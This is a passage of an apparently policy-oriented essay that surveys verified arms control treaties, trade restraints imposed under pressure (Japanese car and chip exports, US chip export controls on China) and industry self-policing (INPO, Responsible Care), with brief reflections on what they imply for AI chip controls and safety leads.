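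Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites, but the balance of power had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind, whereas the 1972 freeze left it with about 1,600 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, compared with 1,054 for the United States. The United States could accept the smaller number because it had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. SALT I did not limit warheads, so the two countries competed in those instead, much as navies had switched to cruisers. The freeze formally expired in 1977, though both sides continued to observe it for years. President Reagan abandoned the SALT limits in 1986.

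The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on the same day as SALT I, was stricter. It let each country defend only two sites against missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 they cut this to one site. The reasoning was that if one side could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would build more to get through. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration wanted disarmament, stability and an advantage over the Soviet Union all at once. Members of the same government could therefore support the treaty for different reasons. Congress was already losing faith in missile defence, which was expensive and might not work, and the United States closed its only site in 1976, within months of finishing it.

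In 1983 American satellites also caught a violation, a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. The United States complained publicly, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty ended in June 2002, six months after President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal. He wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, which the treaty did not bind. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new Russian nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defences.

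### Inspectors at the factory gate

Satellites were less useful for monitoring smaller missiles on trucks, which could move at night and hide in a shed. Talks on these weapons began in 1980. The United States demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time, and the Soviet Union refused because it thought the Americans wanted to study its other weapons. American officials then considered the prospect of Soviet inspectors in their own factories, near stealth technology and radar, and decided they couldn't accept their own proposal. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

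From 1986 the negotiators found a narrower solution, which let each side permanently post inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. Outside the Soviet plant, American inspectors could use a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of a permitted one. A cheat could still hide something elsewhere, but probably not enough to matter. Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the risk of inspection, because the Politburo had concluded that the generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence more than military strength. Cost also mattered, since outside experts estimated that the Soviet armed forces were consuming 15 to 17 percent of national income.

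Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all land-based missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from the other side watched. Each country also had teams at factory gates and could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, falling to 10 by the end. Inspectors gave at least 16 hours' warning before landing in the country and named the site only after they landed. The host then had nine hours to get them there.

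These inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled in the treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and later said that Russia had deployed it. Russia denied this and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. American officials also cited China as a reason for leaving, because it was not a party to the treaty and had built many missiles in the banned range.

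### New START and its expiry

New START was the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in Prague in April 2010. According to Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, it set three ceilings for each side:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers
- 800 launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not

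Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design.

Both governments reported that they had met the ceilings by 2018. Russia complained that the United States had done so partly by not counting submarine launch tubes and bombers it had converted, in Russia's view improperly. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, arguing that it could not admit American inspectors while Washington wanted Russia defeated in Ukraine, though he promised to respect the ceilings. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) adds that Russia also stopped exchanging data.

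Presidents Biden and Putin had already used the only extension the treaty allowed, so it was due to expire on 5 February 2026. Putin offered to keep to the ceilings for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not commit. *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, as saying that real arms control was impossible without China. After the treaty expired, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" one. *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026) reports that China refused to join negotiations because its arsenal was so much smaller. China had at least 600 warheads and was adding about 100 a year, while Russia and the United States had roughly 4,000 each. Russia replied that a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

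Since then the two governments have mostly discussed starting new negotiations. On the day the treaty expired they agreed in Abu Dhabi to restore high-level military contact, and Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reported that their negotiators wanted new arms talks to begin quickly. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but the White House said it knew of no agreement to keep the old ceilings. In July a Russian diplomat told Sputnik that the treaty had lapsed because Washington wanted freedom to expand its deployed forces (*New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability*). DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reported that the talks still had not begun by late September and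 that the Kremlin said they should have started "yesterday".

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits, and that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for the other two to make deep cuts first. But Trump said that morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building, and that this would be hard for him. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable, and that Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply.

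Each country can still use satellites to count the other's silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads on each missile. Either country could load more warheads onto its existing missiles, and the other would find this much harder to detect.

### The conditions for a checked limit

The years between the world wars are the best test of whether a weapon has to be easy to count before rivals can limit it. The same governments, under the same pressure to save money, limited battleships but not aircraft. Tight budgets brought them to the conference but didn't make air forces any easier to check. The Cold War also suggests that high cost alone does little to bring about limits, because both superpowers kept up an enormously expensive arms race for decades.

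The importance of parity is harder to judge. Between 1964 and 1972 the satellites improved and the Soviet Union caught up, so either change could explain why a freeze became acceptable. China's position today suggests that parity matters, since American satellites can see its missile silos and it still refuses to negotiate while its arsenal is smaller. Rivals can agree on an unequal ratio instead, as Japan did in 1922, but the weaker side may reject it once it has the strength or ambition. A third country can also upset a balance between two. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that Washington and Moscow used arms control partly to protect their joint dominance of world politics. That purpose loses much of its appeal as China becomes a third major nuclear power.

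The INF Treaty is the best evidence that negotiators can make inspection tolerable. The countries and the missiles were the same in 1983 and 1987, but inspectors would see much less under the 1987 terms. This was only part of the reason for the agreement. Gorbachev had also come to power, and he and his colleagues were readier than their predecessors to believe that the Americans would not exploit what they saw.

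Sceptics doubt that even verified treaties restrain a determined rival. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, argues that hostile governments won't give up weapons they consider critical, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep an agreement alive. The INF Treaty fits this argument, since the United States stayed in it for five years after first accusing Russia of a violation. The Krasnoyarsk radar is a counterexample, because the Soviet Union gave way after Washington complained. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, credits verified agreements with helping both countries back away from a more dangerous race. He may be right, but the deepest cuts in nuclear arsenals came after 1987, when the rivalry was already fading, so better relations probably explain part of them.

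## Limits on trade and technology accepted under pressure

The INF Treaty bound both countries that signed it, but in trade disputes a stronger country has often demanded a limit that binds only the other side, which agrees because refusing would leave it worse off. A common form is the voluntary export restraint, a cap that an exporting country puts on its own sales, usually to avoid worse measures by the importer. Japan accepted such limits from the United States in the 1980s, and its exporters often earned more under them than before.

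### Japan's cap on car exports

General Motors, Ford and Chrysler together lost a record $4.2 billion in 1980. Petrol prices had nearly doubled after the revolution in Iran, and Americans wanted small cars, which Detroit could not build fast enough. Japan's share of the American market rose from about 9 percent in 1976 to 22 percent in 1980. Ford and the car workers' union asked for protection, but the US International Trade Commission, which judged such requests, rejected theirs by three votes to two. It found that the recession and the shift to small cars had each done more harm than imports. Cohen, in *The Route to Japan's Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles*, calculates that the rise in Japanese imports in 1980 equalled only about 24 percent of Detroit's lost sales.

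The ruling left President Reagan without a clear legal way to restrict imports, although he had promised Chrysler workers that he would slow the "deluge of cars". Congress provided the threat he needed when Senators John Danforth and Lloyd Bentsen introduced a bill to limit imports of Japanese cars to 1.6 million a year for at least three years, mainly to push Japan into a deal. Cohen thinks the bill could not have survived a presidential veto. But Reagan never said he would veto it, so the Japanese government could not be sure it would fail.

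Reagan publicly supported free trade and did not want to ask Japan openly to cap its car exports. He told Japan's foreign minister that he opposed quotas, but that a voluntary limit would "probably" head them off. His trade representative, William Brock, then went to Tokyo with instructions not to suggest any numbers. When the Japanese trade minister offered a one-year cap of 1.7 million cars, Brock telephoned key senators and worried aloud that it would not satisfy Congress. On 1 May 1981 Japan announced a cap of 1.68 million for the first year and a similar one for the second. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had its own reason to agree, because running the cap gave it power over carmakers that had often ignored its advice.

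Japan's cap on car exports to the United States was about 8 percent below its 1980 exports, and the carmakers kept to it. The Japanese government had said the cap would end by March 1984 but extended it under pressure from Congress. Reagan stopped asking for it in March 1985. According to Atsumi (2017), in *A review of Japanese voluntary export restraint (VER) on automobiles*, Japan kept the cap because it feared new disputes, though it raised the limit to 2.3 million cars a year. From 1987 exports fell below the cap as Japanese companies built more of their cars in the United States. By the time Japan ended the cap in March 1994, it restricted exports very little.

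### Who paid for the cap

Scarcity let Japanese companies charge more for each car. McElroy, Creamer and Workman (1985) estimate in their preliminary report for the ITC, *A Review of Recent Developments in the U.S. Automobile Industry*, that the cap added $185 to the average price of a Japanese car in 1981 and $1,300 in 1984. They also estimate that Americans would have bought up to a million more Japanese cars in 1984 without the cap.

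These figures suggest why the exporters did well. In 1984 they could sell 1.85 million cars under the cap, and an extra $1,300 on each comes to about $2.4 billion. But they lost the profit on up to a million more cars that they could have sold. The cap therefore left them better off if they would have earned less than $2,400 on each of those cars. That was around a third of the price and far more than carmakers usually earn. This estimate is rough because part of the price increase paid for better-equipped cars and part went to dealers. The economist Robert Crandall, whom Cohen cites, estimated that the cap raised Japanese profits in 1984 by as much as $3 billion.

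If the United States had instead imposed a $1,300 tariff, Americans would have paid about the same for a Japanese car, but the $2.4 billion would have gone to their own government. Japan would have resisted a tariff, and Reagan had no clear authority to impose one. The windfall in effect paid Japan for its consent, though American negotiators probably did not think of it that way.

American buyers paid for nearly all of this. American carmakers raised their prices too, and McElroy and colleagues put the total cost to consumers between 1981 and 1984 at $15.7 billion. The industry had about 44,000 more jobs in 1984 as a result. Crandall estimated that each job saved in 1983 cost consumers about $160,000. Atsumi describes a 1999 study that found a net cost to the United States of close to $3 billion, but with a margin of error so wide that there may have been no loss.

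The cap also changed what Japan sold. Feenstra's *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos* predicted that exporters would switch to more expensive models because the cap limited the number of cars and not their value, and his later data confirmed this. The larger companies spent their windfall on research and new factories, and moved into the mid-size and luxury cars that made Detroit most of its money. A government briefing paper had warned of this in 1981.

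Americans still disagree about whether the cap was worth it. American Compass' *The cap on cars from Japan, the rescue of Detroit* credits it with saving the American carmakers and bringing Japanese factories to the South. The Cato Institute's *Rewriting Protectionist History* calls it a cautionary tale of high costs and failed objectives. Detroit did use the time to modernise. But Honda had already set up its American manufacturing subsidiary in 1978, so the cap probably sped up Japanese investment more than it caused it. The case is a weak example of restraint because the exporters kept a limit that was making them money.

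### The 1986 semiconductor agreement

American chipmakers asked for help soon after the carmakers. By 1982 Japanese companies dominated the market for DRAMs, the memory chips that hold data while a computer is working. The Americans accused them of dumping, which means selling abroad for less than the home price or the cost of production. They also complained that foreign companies had less than a tenth of Japan's chip market. In *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin (1996) thinks both complaints were poorly supported. Government economists could find no current Japanese rule that kept foreign chips out, and the one Japanese company with verifiable figures for an older type of DRAM had sold it at a healthy profit.

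Refusing a deal would have been expensive for Japan. In March 1986 the US Commerce Department set provisional duties averaging about 40 percent on newer DRAMs, and the duties were likely to become permanent that summer. The House of Representatives voted 408 to 5 to recommend retaliation if Japan did not open its market. An American negotiator said the cabinet was ready to retaliate, which was apparently a bluff. The two governments reached an agreement shortly before midnight on 30 July.

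Under the 1986 semiconductor agreement between the United States and Japan, the Commerce Department would set a minimum American price for each Japanese company's chips every three months, based on that company's costs. Japan also agreed to help foreign chipmakers sell more in Japan. In a secret letter, it recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years, and said it considered this achievable. Japan later denied that it had guaranteed anything. The American government insisted that it had, but could not make the letter public.

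The price floors caused trouble immediately. By late September the American price of a common DRAM had almost doubled. Chips were still cheap in Asia, so traders flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them across the border by car. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, worth more than $40,000 in profit if the price gap was $2 a chip. To raise prices elsewhere, MITI told Japanese companies to cut production, but it had no legal power to make them. In March 1987 the CIA checked compliance by luring sales agents of the Japanese company Oki into selling chips below the minimum price in Hong Kong, and American officials showed the invoices to Japan's negotiators.

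On 17 April 1987 Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. The tariffs on $135 million of these goods were a response to Japanese companies dumping chips in other countries. The tariffs on the other $165 million were a response to the foreign share of Japan's chip market, which had barely moved from 8.5 percent. Japanese companies then began to follow MITI's instructions. Some MITI officials were reportedly pleased, because the tariffs had shown the companies the consequences of disobedience. The United States removed the tariffs for dumping by November, once Japan complied, but kept the others until 1991.

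The governments renewed the agreement that year without the price floors, because American computer makers had organised against them. They also put the 20 percent target into the public text and stated there that it was not a guarantee, a ceiling or a floor. Foreign companies' share reached 20.2 percent in the last quarter of 1992, a year after the original deadline, but fell to about 18 percent by the middle of 1993.

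### American chipmakers or South Korean ones

The agreement's supporters say it saved the American chip industry. The Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* disputes this, and says Japanese chips cost American computer makers 30 to 40 percent more in the late 1980s than before. The gains in memory chips went mostly to Texas Instruments and Micron, the two American companies that still made DRAMs for sale to others. Micron's sales rose sixfold between 1986 and 1988. But no other American chipmaker returned to the business, and a joint venture to build a DRAM factory collapsed in January 1990 because too few companies would pay for it. The market-share target helped a wider group of American companies, whose share of the Japanese market more than doubled.

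Japanese companies gained far more from the higher prices, making about $1.2 billion in 1988 on a single type of DRAM. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) argues that the price floor hurt American industry more than Japanese industry. Japan made about 90 percent of the memory chips, so its companies collected most of the extra profit. The floor also did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers paid less for chips than their foreign competitors did.

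The agreement did not bind South Korea, and high prices helped newcomers cover their costs. Samsung's share of the world market for memory chips rose from 1.4 percent in 1986 to 5.6 percent in 1988 and about 10 percent in 1993. South Korean makers overtook Japanese ones in DRAMs in 1998, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*. Samsung was investing heavily and would probably have grown anyway, so the agreement better explains when it grew than why. Still, limiting one supplier helped a country outside the agreement. The Montreal Protocol reduced this problem by restricting trade with countries that did not join.

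### A pledge not to steal trade secrets

In 2015 the United States used the threat of sanctions to get China to promise limits on commercial hacking. American officials had complained for years that Chinese military hackers were stealing American companies' designs and business plans and passing them to Chinese competitors. The Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people and companies that profited from such theft. In late August, weeks before Xi Jinping was due in Washington, newspapers reported that the administration was preparing to sanction Chinese companies under the order. Xi sent a senior security official to negotiate. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies, or knowingly support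 such theft.

Both countries made the promise, but it required little change from the United States, which said it did not steal secrets for its companies. Neither side gave up ordinary spying on governments. The pledge had no inspectors and no agreed penalty, though the sanctions order remained in force. China reached a similar understanding with Britain that October, and the G20 group of large economies endorsed the principle in November.

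Break-ins became much rarer. The American security company FireEye tracked 72 hacking groups that it believed were working from China or for the Chinese state. By its count, these groups broke into about 60 networks in February 2013 but fewer than 10 in May 2016. The decline began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye suggested several causes, including the indictments, Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and his campaign against corruption, which made it riskier for military hackers to take private work. The steepest fall came in the summer of 2015, when the threat of sanctions was growing, so the threat may have mattered more than the pledge. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, and some hackers had probably become more careful.

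By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken its promise. That December the Justice Department charged two men, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with hacking dozens of technology companies. China denied the accusation. The indictment described a campaign that had run since about 2006, so some of the theft may never have stopped. The United States had also put tariffs on a large part of China's exports that year, which left China with less reason to keep a promise it had made to avoid penalties.

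### Why ASML sells China only its older machines

In the dispute over advanced chips, the companies that would like to sell to China have accepted limits, as have some US-allied governments. China has not agreed to anything.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print a chip's circuits onto silicon. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns, and ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a longer wavelength. A report by the French technology site Clubic, *Les ventes d'ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %* (2026), explains that a chipmaker can still produce very fine patterns with DUV by printing a layer in several passes, but this adds steps and cost.

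ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export an EUV machine. It had one in 2018 for a sale to a Chinese customer, but the government did not renew the licence when it expired in 2019. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had pressed the Dutch to block the sale, because the machine contained too few American parts for Washington to stop it under its own rules. The Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence, and ASML makes some of its key parts in California, so both had reasons to avoid a dispute with Washington. In 2023 the Dutch also began to require licences for the more advanced DUV machines.

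So far ASML has lost less than one might expect. It was due to earn about 20 percent of its 2026 sales, or roughly €9 billion, from machines it could still sell in China. Its Chinese sales rose by 109 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026. International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) reports that the company does not expect to meet all its customers' demand in 2027 or 2028, so another customer will probably buy any EUV machine that China cannot.

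A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would also restrict DUV sales, which would threaten the business ASML has kept. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the bill would speed up China's work on competing machines, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On the same day, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors that serious Chinese competition was still unlikely. He said that losing access to some tools would give China "a lot more motivation", but that it has a very long way to go (Asianet Newsable, *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*, 2026). ASML has an interest in both claims, since the first helps it keep its customers and the second reassures its shareholders. Both can be true if China would try harder but still take many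 years to catch up.

### Nvidia and the rules after November 2026

Nvidia has lost more. It took a $4.5 billion charge in the spring of 2025 because of the H20 ban, and expected to lose another $8 billion in sales the following quarter. In October, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said its share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Both governments contributed to the loss, because by the time Washington lifted the ban in return for 15 percent of the revenue, Nvidia had already lost sales, and Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, in return for a 25 percent share.

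American chipmakers demanded limits on Japan in the 1980s, but Bown's *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (2020) describes them as opposing early measures against China, although they sympathised with the concerns behind them. Their position changed because limits on Japanese exports raised the price of their products, whereas limits on sales to China take away their customers.

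The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules and has repeatedly widened them as buyers found ways around them. Besides blocking sales, the controls of 2022 and 2023 aimed to stop China from making its own advanced chips, which BIS called "critical for military advantage". Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a December 2024 rule that extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and to more goods made outside the United States. But a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data centre abroad that had bought the chips legally.

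A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs an American licence if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS measures this in "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The limit is 12 million. One of Nvidia's H100 chips scores about 16,000, so a data centre reaches the limit with about 750 of them. The other main changes are these:

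- **Chips already installed.** National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs permission if it later starts to serve such customers. Those that already do so have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).
- **More countries.** Exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that somebody will pass them on. Many American-owned companies there are exempt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates also needs licences, except for deals between approved parties.
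- **An older rule removed.** BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a wider system of licences that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and nobody ever enforced. The repeal also ended its controls on exporting model weights, the numbers that a trained AI model consists of.

The rule is not a complete ban. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS will judge applications for data centres case by case. The rule also exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. It may still change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

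China threatened countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule. But China's summary of Xi's talks with Trump two days later did not mention the chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The US-China trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

### Whether controls buy time

Supporters of chip controls argue that slowing China down would give American companies time to be careful and reduce the fear that drives both sides to race. If American companies are a year ahead, they can spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be first, but if their lead is only a month, the same delay would put a Chinese company in front.

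The argument for export controls depends on how the leader uses the extra time. None of the export rules requires an American company to use its lead for safety work, and a company that is a year ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American one. Controls can leave companies time to be cautious, but something else has to make them use it that way. Detroit's carmakers used their years of protection from imports partly to modernise and partly to raise prices.

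Critics reply that controls also shorten the lead in the long run. A Chinese chip designer that could not compete with Nvidia on equal terms now has customers who cannot rely on buying from Nvidia, much as high DRAM prices gave Samsung a market. Clubic reports that Chinese companies are building chip factories to escape dependence on American equipment, and that this explains much of ASML's recent growth there. But ASML has no rival positioned to gain as Samsung did, because nobody else sells EUV machines. The controls have therefore probably slowed China's most advanced chipmaking for now, while giving the country a stronger reason to replace foreign suppliers later. The delay matters more than this added motivation if the critical years for AI come soon, but less if they are decades away.

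The controls may also make it harder to agree on limits. A Chinese official who has watched the United States restrict chips, then chipmaking machines, then rented computing could easily see a proposal to cap AI training as another way to keep China behind. Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan in a similar way. A possible verification tool has already met this kind of suspicion. In May 2025 members of Congress proposed requiring exported AI chips to report their location, which would help catch smugglers and might one day help verify a treaty. That July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip could be secretly tracked or shut down. Nvidia said it could not. The regulator may partly have wanted a reason to steer buyers towards Chinese chips, but suspicion was natural because the proposal came from the government enforcing the controls.

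Japan could end the 1987 tariffs by complying, and the United States lifted them in stages as it did. In 2015 China could avoid sanctions by making a promise. The chip controls offer no similar way out. They are meant to keep China from having the most advanced chips, so Beijing has little to gain by changing its behaviour in the hope of ending them. Washington could offer to relax the controls in exchange for a limit that both countries keep, but so far it has relaxed them mainly for a share of Nvidia's revenue.

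## Industries that policed themselves

Japan's chipmakers ignored their government's production limits until American tariffs hurt them. In a few other industries, competitors have set their own limits and tried to hold one another to them, usually after a disaster at one company damaged all the others, because the public rarely distinguishes a careful company from a careless one.

Companies that share a danger have a reason to want common rules, but each may still profit by breaking them. Suppose 26 companies run nuclear plants, and a serious accident at any of them would cost every company $5 billion. A better safety programme costs a company $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident at its own plants by one in a thousand. This saves the company $5 million a year on average, so it loses money if it acts alone. If all 26 adopt the programme, each saves an average of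 $130 million a year for its $10 million. But a company that quietly dropped the programme would be $5 million a year better off, so the industry needs someone to check on members and a penalty of more than $5 million a year for those who don't comply.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent after the accident, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it.

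INPO inspected each plant every two years, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied it in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. A team had about 20 members. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two on the report. INPO has since made some visits smaller at plants that perform well. In its chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO reports a budget of about $110 million and a staff of 375, and says it expected utilities to lend another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

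INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down. When the oil spill commission reported, about 40 percent of plants had a 1, 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president read all the grades aloud to the utilities' chief executives in a private room, and the head of a company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, and a former nuclear executive compared that recognition to winning an Academy Award.

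Besides embarrassment, plants with poor grades face higher insurance premiums than plants with good ones. The insurer, which the utilities own together, sees INPO's findings. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and none had tried. INPO can also suspend a member. If it learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the operator has not reported this, INPO makes sure that the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), finds out.

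From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep at work. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not satisfy the inspectors, and in 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a plan to restart it, a panel of industry experts assembled by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO needed more than two years and a government order to get its way, but other utilities took its warnings more seriously afterwards.

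INPO keeps its grades and reports secret so that plant staff will speak openly. It told Congress's audit office, the GAO, that publication would make utilities defensive and lead them to aim only for the legal minimum. But the secrecy can also keep safety information from the public. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC did not publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC had also cut one type of special inspection from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. However, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

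### Whether INPO made the plants safer

American reactors have run much better since 1979. They produced less than 60 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s. The oil spill commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a collective radiation accident rate one-sixth of its 1980s level. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

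It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. All the utilities joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 modelling study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, damage that both INPO and the NRC had missed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an organisation funded by the utilities can judge them impartially.

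INPO probably helped, since people who run reactors found faults in other people's reactors and had ways to get them fixed. The benefit was partly commercial. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Utilities gave up some independence and money but got more electricity to sell, so INPO is a milder case of restraint than it first appears.

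### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care the next year. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, adopted it in 1989 and required every member to take part. The industry needed to repair its reputation, since the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990.

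Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices but set their own targets. The pollution code called for continuing reductions but specified no amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

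In 2000 King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether joining Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, had made companies cleaner. They used the emissions that 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, had reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those companies were members, mostly large ones, and they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals, giving more weight to those with a lower limit on how much a company could spill without notifying the authorities. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and compared the prediction with the actual figure.

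Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but non-members sped up their reductions after 1990 while members continued at about their old pace. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during those years, so that test was weak. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that membership reduced pollution, but only weak evidence that it made companies worse.

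Companies that expected trouble cutting their emissions may have joined to get help or deflect criticism, which would make the programme look worse than it was. In their working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this by using the fact that a company joins as a whole. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might persuade its owner to join, but would not directly change what the owner's plant in Louisiana emits. With data on 2,735 plants up to 2001, they still found no reduction in pollution from membership. In several versions of the calculation, members' toxic air pollution per worker rose by 7 to 9 percent compared with similar plants.

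The best evidence in the programme's favour comes from data on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents. Both methods found a reduction, but its size is uncertain. A likely reason for the reduction is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. Companies therefore have a reason to follow advice on preventing explosions even if nobody punishes them for ignoring it.

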